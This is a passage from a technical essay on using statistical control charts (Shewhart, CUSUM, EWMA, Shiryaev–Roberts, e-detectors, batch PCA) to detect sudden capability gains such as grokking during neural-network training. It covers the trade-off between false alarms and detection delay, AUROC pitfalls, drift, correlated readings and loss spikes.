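Wang and colleagues chose the alarm rule without tuning it on the test runs, which used new seeds. Five of these runs grokked and 12 did not. They left out runs with the strongest weight decay, which generalised without the usual long delay. The results for three alarm rules were:

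| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught in time | Other runs falsely flagged | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 times baseline once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| Above 10 times baseline twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Above 20 times baseline once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

The chosen rule flagged ten runs before any event, and six of those flags were false alarms. If only 5 of 100 runs contained a jump, the same rates would give about 4 correct alarms and 47 or 48 false ones.

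These figures are uncertain because there were few runs. The 95% intervals are 28% to 99.5% for the share of jumps caught, 21% to 79% for the false-alarm rate per run, and 142 to 2,426 steps for the median lead. The median lead excludes the fifth grokking run, whose alarm came after the event. Including it reduces the median to 574 steps.

On another set of seeds, with 5 grokking runs and 11 others, the same rule raised no alarms, so it missed every jump. Across both sets, it caught 4 of 10 jumps and falsely flagged 6 of 23 other runs.

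Some of the false alarms might have been very early warnings, because Wang and colleagues stopped counting at step 6,000 and some networks without weight decay generalised only after more than 500,000 steps. Even so, an alarm half a million steps early would be of little practical use.

### How a high AUROC can hide a poor alarm

The detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) on the new seeds was about 0.93, which sounds much better than its alarm performed. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen run with a jump gets a higher score than a randomly chosen run without one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Five grokking runs and 12 others make 60 pairs, so 0.93 means that the grokking run scored higher in about 56 of them.

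AUROC measures how well a signal ranks runs, which isn't enough to set an alarm limit. Suppose the highest residuals are 30 to 50 times baseline in the runs that grok and 5 to 25 times baseline in the others. The AUROC is 1, but a limit of 10 times baseline could falsely flag half of the other runs. A limit of 27 would separate the groups, but the developer would have to see all the runs to choose it. If every residual were ten times smaller with another set of seeds, the ranking would still be perfect, but the limit of 10 would never raise an alarm.

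The reported AUROC of 0.93 ranks whole runs and ignores when each alarm came. The run with the late alarm counts as a miss for the monitor, but its high residual still improves the AUROC. This is why the AUROC can exceed 0.90, which would be its maximum if one score had produced both it and the alarm's results. A stricter limit than the chosen one could catch at most 80% of the jumps, and a looser one at most 100%, so the largest possible area would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.90.

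The choice of negative runs can also make the ranking look better. Twelve runs did not grok, which matches the count for four seeds at each of three weaker weight-decay settings, so the groups may divide by weight decay. If so, a developer could have told the two groups apart before training by looking at the settings.

The total size of the parameters shows the same difference between ranking runs and warning of jumps. On a different pool of 22 runs, Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.98 for the highest parameter size in each run and 0.41 for the highest residual. But when they set an alarm limit for each signal on one set of seeds and tested it on another, the parameter size raised no alarms, while the residual detected three of four jumps with a median lead of about 274 steps.

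Wang and colleagues also tried the procedure on the network's hidden activity instead of its answers, but it raised no alarm in any of four grokking runs. They designed the procedure for single numbers and suspect that it handles the many dimensions of hidden activity badly. Their working detector therefore monitors the network's output, which requires the correct answers.

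## Control charts and the price of fewer false alarms

Wang and colleagues' stricter alarm rules produced fewer false alarms but missed more jumps. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1920s. They have worked out how to combine weak evidence from many readings, and how much a given reduction in false alarms delays detection.

The basic theory of control charts assumes that readings are independent and normally distributed, with a mean that stays constant until it shifts at some unknown moment. Distances are measured in standard deviations, or sigma. Signals in a training run drift, and neighbouring readings resemble each other, so a real monitor will usually do worse than the figures below.

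### Shewhart's chart

Walter Shewhart designed the first control charts to separate two sources of variation. Common causes are the many small influences always present in a process, such as slight differences in raw material. A special cause is something new, such as a worn tool. In a training run, the random order of the data would be a common cause, and a newly forming circuit would be a special cause.

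Engineers set up the chart in two stages. They first estimate the mean and the usual variation from past readings and draw limits around the mean. When a point falls outside the limits, the operator stops the process and looks for a special cause, as Maghsoodloo explains in course notes on quality control. If the operator finds one, the engineers correct it and remove the point from the data. If not, the alarm was false and the point stays in. Once the process is in control, engineers often switch to fixed limits for monitoring new readings, according to SAS's *Characteristics of Shewhart Charts*. For a training monitor, the past readings would have to come from earlier runs or from earlier in the same run.

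SQC Online's *About Control Charts* gives the example of a product that should weigh 100 grams. If item weights have a standard deviation of 5 grams and each point on the chart is the average of ten items, the limits are 100 ± 3 × 5/√10, or about 95.3 and 104.7 grams.

These are three-sigma limits, the American standard. When nothing has changed, 0.27% of points fall outside them by chance, which is one false alarm every 370 points on average. If the mean then rises by one sigma, the upper limit is only two sigma away from the new mean. About 2.3% of points now fall outside, so the chart takes 44 points on average to catch the shift. Wider limits reduce false alarms, but the delay grows quickly:

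| Limits | Average readings until a false alarm | Average readings to catch a one-sigma shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 22 | 6 |
| 2.5 sigma | 81 | 15 |
| 3 sigma | 370 | 44 |
| 3.5 sigma | 2,149 | 161 |

Widening the control limits from 3 to 3.5 sigma cuts false alarms to about a sixth but adds 117 readings to the detection delay. Most training runs that researchers have studied have fewer than 117 public checkpoints.

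### Run rules

Engineers tried to speed up the chart with run rules, which raise an alarm at unusual patterns among points inside the limits. The best-known set comes from the Western Electric Company. SQC Online's *Western Electric Company (WECO) Rules* lists three that supplement the three-sigma limits:

- two of the last three points lie between 2 and 3 sigma on the same side of the mean
- four of the last five points lie between 1 and 3 sigma on the same side
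- eight points in a row lie on the same side.

Each rule adds false alarms. When nothing has changed, eight points in a row on one side of the center line are as likely as eight identical results in a row from a fair coin, which take 255 tosses on average. Adding this rule to the three-sigma limits gives a combined rate of about 1/370 + 1/255, or one false alarm every 150 readings. For all four rules together, the encyclopedia article *Western Electric rules* gives a rate of one in 91.75. In a run with 100 readings, the chance of at least one false alarm is 24% with the limits alone and about two thirds with all four rules.

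SAS describes another rule, in which seven steadily increasing points indicate a trend. Many training signals rise for long stretches while nothing unusual is happening, so this rule would raise alarms in almost every run.

### Charts with a memory

A Shewhart chart without run rules uses only the latest reading. Two other charts combine it with earlier ones. The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives recent readings more weight:

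new average = λ × reading + (1 − λ) × previous average

An exponentially weighted moving average with λ = 0.2 gives the latest reading a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and so on. When nothing has changed, the standard deviation of this average settles at √(λ/(2 − λ)) times σ, the standard deviation of a single reading, which here is σ/3. Limits set at three standard deviations of the average are therefore σ above and below the mean, and a lasting shift of σ in the readings moves the average towards one of those limits.

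The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up how far readings exceed a reference value k:

S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

Here x is the latest reading, measured in sigma from the usual mean, and the alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold h. When nothing has changed, x averages 0, so each step lowers S by k on average and S keeps returning to zero. After an upward shift larger than k, S tends to climb.

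In the following invented example, the mean rises by about one sigma after the second reading. The CUSUM uses k = 0.5 and h = 5, and the EWMA uses λ = 0.2.

| Reading | x | x − 0.5 | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.62 |
| 6 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 1.8 | 0.46 |
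| 7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 5.2 (alarm) | 0.98 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm at the tenth reading, eight readings after the shift. The EWMA is just below its limit of 1. No single reading comes near three sigma, and none of the three run rules would have raised an alarm either. The CUSUM was last at zero after reading 2, which also gives an estimate of when the change began.

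To catch falls as well as rises, engineers run a second sum that adds −x − k at each step. JMP, a maker of statistical software, uses k = 0.5 and h = 5 as its defaults and publishes the average run lengths of this two-sided chart next to those of a Shewhart chart:

| Shift in the mean (sigma) | Shewhart chart | Two-sided CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
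| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM gives fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart and still catches a one-sigma shift four times as fast. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (Lau and Gandy, 2012) gives an average run length of about 930 between false alarms for the one-sided chart. Using two such sums, one for each direction, doubles the false alarm rate and halves the run length, which confirms the figure of 465 for the two-sided chart.

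The Shewhart chart is faster for shifts of three sigma or more. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a 2021 survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues, also cites a proof that, for a given false-alarm rate, this chart has the highest chance of catching a change at the first reading after it occurs. If an internal signal jumped by many sigma between two checkpoints, a developer would gain nothing from a more complicated chart.

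### Why k is half the shift

The CUSUM is a running comparison of two hypotheses. For each reading, a statistician can calculate how probable it is if the mean has shifted by δ and how probable it is if nothing has changed. The logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities is the log-likelihood ratio. For normal readings it works out as

log-likelihood ratio = δ × (x − δ/2)

When k is δ/2, S is therefore a sum of log-likelihood ratios divided by δ. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, notes that this choice gives the shortest average delay for a shift of δ among all CUSUM charts with the same false-alarm rate. For a one-sigma shift, δ is 1 and k is 0.5. The reading of 2.1 in the example added 1.6 to the sum because it was about five times (e^1.6) as probable after the shift as before it.

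### What the CUSUM is optimal for

The British statistician E. S. Page proposed the CUSUM in 1954 as a practical tool, without proving that it was the best possible. To prove that, statisticians first had to define "best". False alarms are easy to measure by the average run length γ, the expected number of readings before an alarm when nothing changes. Delay is harder to measure because it depends on when the change comes and on the chart's value at that moment. In the example, if the change had come after reading 5, the sum would already have been halfway to the threshold.

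In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed the strictest definition, worst-case delay. It is the longest average delay over every possible moment of change and every possible sequence of readings before it (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). For the CUSUM, the worst case is a change that comes when S is zero, its lowest possible value. Lorden proved that the CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that, at any false-alarm rate, no other procedure with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay. His proof assumes that the readings are independent and that the statistician knows their distribution both before and after the change.

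In the early 1960s, Albert Shiryaev assumed that a change has the same small probability ρ of happening at each reading. Under this assumption, the best chart tracks the probability that the change has already happened and sounds the alarm when this passes a threshold. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, simulated this chart for a one-sigma shift with ρ = 0.01. When 0.56% of alarms came before the change, the average delay was 13.9 readings. Making these false alarms a thousand times rarer raised the average delay to 27.6 readings. To use Shiryaev's chart during training, a developer would need to estimate how likely a jump is at each checkpoint.

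Moshe Pollak considered Lorden's definition too pessimistic, and in 1985 proposed averaging over what happened before the change and taking only the worst moment of change. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko (2015), in *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods*, report that researchers had found the exact best procedure under this definition in only two special cases. A close relative of the CUSUM, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, is nearly optimal for it. The CUSUM uses the single most likely starting point of the change, while Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points:

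R = (1 + previous R) × likelihood ratio of the latest reading

The choice between the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts charts rarely matters, and a developer will lose far more by choosing a poor signal than by choosing the wrong chart. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, calculated the delays of both charts for a one-sigma shift and an average run length of 10,000. The worst-case delay was 14.8 readings for the CUSUM and 15.7 for Shiryaev–Roberts. When the change came long after the start, with the chart restarting after each false alarm, the delays were 14.3 and 14.2.

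### How much delay fewer false alarms cost

Lorden's work also gives a simple formula for the delay:

delay ≈ log(γ) / I

The logarithm is the natural one. I is the average log-likelihood ratio of a reading after the change, so it measures how much information each reading carries about the change. For a shift of δ standard deviations in the mean of a normally distributed signal, I = δ²/2.

The formula is a distance divided by a speed. After the change, the sum of log-likelihood ratios climbs by I per reading on average. The distance is the threshold, and log(γ) is always high enough for the following reasons:

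1. A CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new test at every reading and sounding the alarm as soon as any of the tests reaches the threshold.
2. When nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio in each test has an average of 1. It therefore has at most a 1 in γ chance of ever reaching γ.
3. Lorden proved that if each test has at most this chance of a false alarm, the first false alarm from any of them takes at least γ readings on average.

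For a one-sigma shift, I is 0.5, so with an average run length of 10,000 the detection delay is 9.21/0.5, or about 18 readings. If a developer measures a signal at 100 checkpoints, about 1% of runs will have a false alarm, and the delay will take up almost a fifth of the run.

Moustakides and colleagues' calculations show how accurate the formula is for an average run length of 10,000:

| Shift (sigma) | I | Delay by the formula | Calculated worst-case delay of the CUSUM |
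|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,842 | 605 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 184,207 | 5,637 |

The formula overestimates the delay for a one-sigma shift, partly because its threshold of log(γ) is higher than necessary. For an average run length of 10,000, the formula uses a threshold of 9.2, but the CUSUM needs only 7.4. The formula is much better at predicting how much a further reduction in false alarms adds to the delay. Raising the average run length from 1,000 to 10,000 should add log(10)/0.5, or 4.6 readings, and in the calculations the delay rose from 10.3 to 14.8. On the Shewhart chart, making false alarms only six times rarer added 117 readings.

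Neither the formula nor the chart works for very small shifts. With a shift of 0.01 sigma, an alarm comes after 5,637 readings on average, compared with 10,000 if nothing has changed, so an alarm is hardly evidence that anything has changed.

In the formula, the delay also depends much more on the size of the shift than on the strictness of the alarm. Halving the shift quadruples the delay, while making false alarms ten times rarer adds only a few readings. Reducing the noise in a signal, for instance by computing it on more test sequences, can therefore shorten the delay considerably. If this halved the standard deviation, a one-sigma shift would become a two-sigma shift, and I would rise from 0.5 to 2.

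All these delays are averages. For a one-sigma shift and an average run length of 10,000, a random-walk approximation gives a standard deviation of about 7 readings around the mean of 15, so some alarms will take well over 20 readings. A developer who needs a reliable lead time has to plan for these slow alarms.

### Measuring more often

The delay is a number of readings, so measuring more often can shorten it in training steps. Suppose a developer charts a signal in a Pythia run of 143,000 steps and wants a false alarm in about 1.4% of runs. Each tenfold increase in the number of readings requires a tenfold increase in γ, which adds 4.6 readings to the delay for a one-sigma shift:

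| Spacing of readings | Required γ | Delay in readings | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 10,000 | 15 | 15,000 |
| 100 steps | 100,000 | 19 | 1,900 |
| 10 steps | 1,000,000 | 24 | 240 |

With a reading every ten steps, even a gap of 500 steps between the signal and the behaviour would leave a lead time of about 260 steps. This assumes that readings ten steps apart are independent. If they are nearly identical, each new reading adds very little information, and taking readings more often will shorten the detection delay by much less.

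### The cost of watching many signals

A developer who does not know which component will matter may want to chart hundreds of them, but each chart adds its own false alarms. The same formula gives the extra delay from keeping the total number of false alarms down.

As Xie and colleagues explain, the time to a false alarm on charts like the CUSUM has a nearly exponential distribution. The chance that one chart with average run length g has raised no false alarm by reading t is therefore about e^(−t/g). For m independent charts, the chance that none has raised one is this number to the power m, or e^(−mt/g). The first false alarm from any of them then comes after g/m readings on average. To keep an overall average run length of γ, the developer has to give each chart an average run length of mγ. If the change appears on one chart, the delay becomes

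log(mγ)/I = log(γ)/I + log(m)/I

The second term is the cost of watching m charts. For a one-sigma shift, it comes to:

| What the developer charts | Number of charts | Extra delay in readings |
|---|---|---|
| The possible frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' addition network | 56 | 8 |
| An invented set of signals | 100 | 9 |
| The attention heads in Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | 14 |
| The features in one of Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoders | 16,384 | 19 |

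Going from one chart to more than 16,000 therefore only about doubles the delay. In Moustakides and colleagues' figures, a hundredfold increase in the average run length, from 100 to 10,000, adds 9.0 readings to the delay, and the formula gives 9.2. The added delay is four times as long if the shift is only half a sigma. Signals inside a network are rarely independent, but this usually shortens the added delay, because correlated charts tend to raise their false alarms together.

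Searching widely adds little delay as long as one chart shows a clear change, but it does not help if the change is spread thinly over many components. In that case, the developer could add up the evidence from several charts. Four independent signals that each shift by half a sigma carry 4 × 0.125 = 0.5 units of information per reading, as much as one signal that shifts by a full sigma. But the developer would have to know in advance which four to combine, or accept the extra delay of searching through the possible combinations.

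### Changes of unknown size

The optimality proof assumes that the statistician knows how large the shift will be, but a developer charting a new signal will not. A CUSUM with the wrong k still detects shifts, but more slowly. JMP's chart, which uses a k of 0.5 for one-sigma shifts, takes 38 readings to catch a shift of half a sigma. In Moustakides and colleagues' calculations, a chart designed for half a sigma takes about 31 at a similar false-alarm rate. At a quarter of a sigma, the JMP chart needs 139 readings, because the average reading after the shift is still below k and so the sum has no tendency to climb.

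One solution is to estimate the size of the shift from the readings themselves. The generalised likelihood ratio chart considers every possible starting point and, for each one, uses the shift that fits the readings since then best. For a normal signal, the evidence for a shift over the last n readings is

(sum of the last n readings)² / (2n)

In the ten-reading example, the last eight readings add up to 9.2, so the evidence is 84.6/16, or 5.3. Every other starting point gives a lower value. The chart correctly places the change after reading 2 and estimates its size as 9.2/8, or 1.15 sigma.

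This evidence can never be lower than the CUSUM's, because the chart uses whichever shift fits the readings best. That flexibility also gives it more ways to fit noise, so it needs a higher threshold for the same false-alarm rate. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that when false alarms are very rare, the delay is still close to log(γ)/I for whatever shift occurs, as it would be if the shift's size were known in advance. The chart has to keep old readings because it cannot update a single running sum. This is no problem with a few hundred checkpoints, but for long records statisticians limit the search to a window of recent readings.

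A mixture chart averages the likelihood ratio over a range of possible shifts, weighting each by its plausibility. Another option is to design an ordinary CUSUM for the least detectable change that still matters. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that this robust chart can do considerably better than the generalised likelihood ratio when false alarms are only moderately rare. Training monitors probably fall in this range, because a run rarely has more than a few thousand readings.

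### Gradual changes

In the classical theory the signal shifts all at once, but progress measures usually rise gradually. Suppose a signal climbs by 0.05 sigma per reading. Ignoring noise, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 stays at zero for the first ten readings, because the signal has not yet risen above k. It then takes another 14 to reach a threshold of 5. The total delay is 24 readings, more than twice the delay for a sudden one-sigma shift, and by then the signal has risen by 1.2 sigma. If the signal climbs half as fast, the delay is 40 readings.

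Some of the gap is therefore lost while the change is still too small to detect. In Nanda and colleagues' addition network, for example, a monitor could have detected the early rise in excluded loss only once it exceeded the noise. Knoth's software *Package ‘spc’* (2024) can calculate average run lengths for CUSUM and EWMA charts when the mean drifts, so a developer could work out how much of the gap would be lost for a particular slope before choosing a threshold.

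A signal may also change in stages. Xie and colleagues give the example of a power network, which goes through a series of temporary states after a line fails. Readings from the Cincinnati bearing test similarly rose, fell and rose again. If the signal falls back below k before a CUSUM reaches its threshold, the CUSUM loses the evidence it has accumulated.

### Charts that need fewer assumptions

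The charts described so far require a full description of the signal's normal behaviour, including the shape of its distribution. Internal signals are often skewed or bounded, and a normal distribution can badly underestimate how often extreme values occur. E-detectors, a newer family of charts, can guarantee an average run length under much weaker assumptions.

They replace the likelihood ratio with an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing has changed, whatever the earlier readings were. The chart combines the e-values in the same way as the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure:

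R = (1 + previous R) × e-value of the latest reading

When nothing has changed, multiplying by the e-value does not raise R on average, so R grows by at most 1 per reading on average, and its average after n readings is at most n. Similarly, the average value of R when an alarm sounds is at most the average number of readings taken by then. If the alarm sounds when R reaches γ, the average time to a false alarm is therefore at least γ readings.

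The prefix-matching score for induction heads is a suitable signal because it always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a developer knows only that a head's score averages at most 0.05 before the circuit forms. A possible e-value is

e = 1 + 4 × (score − 0.05)

This is never below 0.8, and it averages at most 1 if the assumption about the score holds. If the score then rises to 0.3 and stays there, each e-value is 2 and R roughly doubles at every reading. If R starts at zero, it passes 10,000 at the thirteenth reading.

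The developer did not need to know the distribution of the score or how much it would rise. The factor of 4 affects only the speed of detection. A larger factor would speed up detection of a big rise but would lose more evidence at every low reading. The guarantee still depends on the limit of 0.05. If the head's score rose slowly for a harmless reason, the e-values would average more than 1 and false alarms could become much more frequent.

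### An optimal chart on the wrong signal

These methods minimise the delay between a change in the signal and the alarm, but no chart can affect whether the signal changes before the capability jump. If the signal shifts by one sigma ten readings before the jump, a CUSUM with an average run length of 10,000 will sound its alarm about five readings after the jump. By Moustakides' theorem, no chart with the same false-alarm rate can have a shorter worst-case delay.

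The average run length also leaves out one kind of false alarm, because it counts only alarms that sound while the signal is unchanged. A statistician would treat the alarms in Yang's three runs that did not generalise as correct detections of a real change in the signal, but a developer waiting for the capability would treat them as false alarms.

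## Fitting a control chart to a training run

When a factory makes the same part all day, engineers can measure the usual variation and set limits around it. A network is supposed to change during training, so it has no in-control state to compare new readings with. To use a control chart, a developer has to find something that stays constant in a healthy run, such as the difference between a signal and its expected path.

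### Drift and correlated readings

A CUSUM with the usual settings raises an alarm about 24 readings after a signal starts to climb by 0.05 sigma per reading. If the climb is part of healthy training, every run will set off a false alarm. Wider limits only delay the alarm, because the signal will have risen by 10 sigma after 200 readings.

Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, since each is the previous network with a little more training. The harm this does depends on how the developer estimates sigma. Engineers often use the differences between neighbouring readings, so that slow drift does not inflate the estimate. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of φ, the estimate is too small by a factor of √(1 − φ), and the limits end up too close to the mean:

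| Correlation φ | True position of the "three-sigma" limits | Healthy readings outside them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 sigma | 0.27% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 sigma | 3.4% |
| 0.8 | 1.3 sigma | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 sigma | 34% |

At a correlation of 0.5, about one healthy reading in 30 falls outside the limits, instead of one in 370.

A Shewhart chart works well on correlated readings if sigma is right. Mulder, Morris and Martin (2003) calculated in *Computation of the Performance of Shewhart Control Charts* that, with the right sigma, correlation lengthens the average time to a false alarm. To keep that average at 370 readings, the limits have to narrow from 3.00 sigma to 2.98 at a correlation of 0.5, and to 2.71 at 0.9. But finding the right sigma takes a long, stable record. At a correlation of 0.9, 100 readings provide about as much information about the mean as five independent ones.

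Correlated readings make a CUSUM give false alarms more often, even when sigma is right. The chart adds readings up and relies on random errors cancelling out, but correlated errors cancel much more slowly. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the one-sided chart's average run length is about 930 for independent readings and, by a random-walk approximation, roughly 100 at a correlation of 0.5.

A higher threshold restores the false-alarm rate but lengthens the delay. Xie and colleagues describe a generalised CUSUM that scores each reading by its probability given the earlier ones. Its delay is still approximately log(γ)/I when false alarms are rare. If each reading depends only on the one before, correlation multiplies the information I by (1 − φ)/(1 + φ). For a one-sigma shift and an average run length of 10,000, this approximate delay rises from 18 readings without correlation to 55 at a correlation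 of 0.5 and 350 at 0.9.

Sudden shifts are an exception. Mulder and colleagues also charted residuals, the differences between each reading and a prediction from the previous one. The first residual after a shift contains the whole shift, while later ones contain only a share 1 − φ, where φ is the correlation between successive readings. When φ is 0.9, a one-sigma shift moves the first residual by 2.3 of its own standard deviations and the rest by only 0.23. The chart therefore has one good chance to catch a sudden shift, at the first reading after it. A gradual change doesn't produce such a large first residual, so the chart is less likely to catch it this way.

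### Planned changes and loss spikes

Developers change the training process during a run, and a chart calibrated before the change may be wrong after it. In the earlier example of a single weight, a tenfold cut in the learning rate reduced the variance about tenfold. Three-sigma limits set before the cut would lie more than nine of the new sigmas from the mean, and the chart would miss almost everything. The timing of the warning can also change. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) found that halving the learning rate in small language models made the gap between a precursor and its skill about 2.3 times as long.

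A new data mixture can move many signals at once. The developer knows when the mixture changes and can restart the chart, but a restart discards the evidence collected so far, and a new baseline takes time to establish. The new data may also teach the model a new skill, so the chart could be least sensitive just when a jump is most likely.

Loss spikes are sudden, usually brief rises in the loss. A spike that pushes a charted signal 8 sigma above its mean adds 7.5 to the CUSUM, which is enough to set off the alarm. Capping each reading at 3 sigma would limit the addition to 2.5, so a single reading could not set off the alarm if the CUSUM started at zero.

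Developers already run automatic alarms for loss spikes. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes a monitor with two thresholds. It raises an alarm only if the loss stays above the lower threshold for a whole window of recent steps, which filters out momentary spikes, and also reaches the higher one, which filters out harmless plateaus. After a severe spike, the system returns to the last stable checkpoint and restarts training. A capability chart would have to return to the same checkpoint, or it would include evidence from steps that are no longer part of the run.

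Warnings before a spike are less reliable. In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) tested two warning signals on transformers learning modular addition. A measure of how jagged the loss curve was warned of all 23 spikes in advance, and a more elaborate statistic warned of 22. Each also raised 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates. At that rate, a run as long as Pythia's would have about 35.

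### Charting departures from an expected path

The most direct way to correct for drift is to predict the signal's path and chart the residuals. If the prediction is good, the residuals of a healthy run scatter around zero.

Extending the run's own recent trend is risky. If a developer fits a straight line to 50 independent readings and extends it over the next 50, the line's standard error reaches about 0.74 sigma by the end. The error also tends to grow in one direction, so it looks like a real change on a CUSUM.

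Differencing charts the change from one reading to the next, which avoids long predictions and turns a steady climb into a constant. It works well for signals whose changes are nearly independent, but badly when most of the noise is measurement error, because each difference contains the errors of two readings. If a signal with independent noise starts to climb by 0.05 sigma per reading, the differences shift by only 0.035 of their own standard deviation. A chart designed for independent differences would need hundreds of readings to detect this shift, while a chart of residuals from a correct prediction would detect the climb in about 24.

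Differencing worked best in Karlov and Kravatskiy's experiments on small image classifiers. At a chosen step, they froze layers, removed half the weights or cut the learning rate. They then tried to detect the intervention from the weight norm, using either the average size of its step-to-step changes or an estimate of how many independent quantities were driving it. When the interventions came at a fixed step, both methods detected all but one of the strong ones without false alarms, but the average change took half as long. When the timing varied, only the average change still detected them all without false alarms. These interventions were abrupt, however, and a slowly forming circuit would be harder to detect.

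A latent-state model treats the readings as noisy measurements of hidden quantities, such as the signal's current level and slope. It works in a loop:

1. Predict the next reading from the estimated level and slope.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual reading. The result is called the innovation.
3. Use the innovation to update the estimates, then repeat.

If the model is right, the innovations in a healthy run are independent and average zero, so they suit an ordinary control chart. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to single training steps. It treats each proposed update as a prediction and checks its effect with a separate measurement, such as the loss on held-out data. A large departure from recent behaviour suggests that training is becoming unstable.

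To detect a new capability, the developer would have to choose how quickly the chart's baseline model adapts. If it adapts fast, it will soon include the growth of a new circuit in the normal slope, but if it adapts slowly, ordinary bends in the training curve will cause false alarms.

### Self-starting charts

A self-starting chart needs no earlier runs. It compares each reading with the mean and standard deviation of all previous readings in the same run, so it can start after only a few readings. The drawback is that readings taken after a change soon enter the baseline.

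A self-starting chart is weakest early in training, when language models form many of their basic circuits, because readings taken after a change quickly shift a short baseline. If the mean rises by one sigma after 20 readings, then 20 readings later half of the baseline comes from after the change, and the apparent shift has shrunk to half a sigma. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 then stops climbing. Ignoring noise, it peaks at about 4.1, below its threshold of 5. With 50 readings before the change, it would reach the threshold within 13 readings of it.

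It also does not correct for drift, so the developer still has to remove the ordinary trend first, either by differencing or by modeling the expected path.

### Batch process monitoring

A batch process in chemical engineering is much closer to a training run. Engineers load a reactor with ingredients, take it through a planned sequence of temperatures and pressures, and empty it at the end. Conditions change throughout, but each batch should follow roughly the same path as the last. In *Monitoring Batch Processes Using Multiway Principal Component Analysis*, Nomikos and MacGregor developed charts that need only a database of past successful batches.

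Their later paper, *Multivariate SPC Charts for Monitoring Batch Processes* (1995), applies the method to 55 batches from a DuPont polymer reactor. Each batch took about two hours, and the laboratory's quality result usually arrived at least 12 hours after that. The analysis went as follows:

1. They put the whole history of each batch in one row of a table. With 10 measurements at each of 100 times, a row has 1,000 numbers.
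2. They subtracted the average of each column. This removes the average trajectory, and with it most of the ordinary change.
3. They divided each column by its standard deviation, so that a departure counts for more at times when batches usually agree.
4. They used principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the remaining variation.
5. They looked for batches with unusual amounts of these patterns, or with a lot of variation that the patterns did not explain.

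Seven batches, numbers 49 to 55, stood out. Five had clearly failed the quality test, and the other two were close to or just over the limit. Three other batches that had clearly failed did not stand out. This first analysis used finished batches. For live monitoring, Nomikos and MacGregor set limits from normal batches only and compared a new batch with those limits as it progressed.

A developer could do the same with training runs, by comparing a signal at each step with its average at that step in earlier runs. This would allow for any learning-rate or data changes that the runs had in common. But a frontier run has few or no comparable predecessors, because developers rarely train a very large model twice with the same recipe. With few runs, the estimate of the usual variation is so uncertain that the limits have to be very wide. If the runs' values at a given step are normally distributed,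 these limits give the standard false-alarm rate of 0.27% per reading:

| Earlier runs | Limits, in estimated standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible to calculate |
| 2 | 289 |
| 4 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 4.3 |
| 36 | 3.3 |

Small trial runs take less compute to repeat, but control limits set on them may not suit a larger model. Karlov and Kravatskiy set an alarm threshold for their more elaborate statistic on a small image classifier, then applied it to the larger ResNet-18. The alarm went off in every run in which they froze most of the network, but it did not go off within the 5,000 updates allowed when they removed weights or cut the learning rate.

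The choice of earlier runs matters as much as their number. The reference runs have to be negative runs, meaning runs that did not acquire the capability. If all of them acquired it, the average trajectory includes the growth of the capability's circuit, and a new run that acquires it on schedule will look normal.

Doan and Srinivasan, in *Augmented dynamic PCA approach for online monitoring of multi–phase batch processes*, list differences in batch length and in the timing of key events among the method's main difficulties. Training has the same problem, since a skill can appear at very different steps with different seeds. A harmless circuit that forms a little early could look like a large departure from the average.

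### Two baselines tested on real training runs

Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, ran three sequential charts (CUSUM, EWMA and Page–Hinkley) on records of real training runs of small image encoders, which turn pictures into lists of numbers. Kakati generated the pictures from three known factors and measured how well a simple readout could recover those factors from the encoder. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, recovery improved and then worsened abruptly. This was a loss of capability rather than a gain, but detecting either requires finding a change within a drifting signal.

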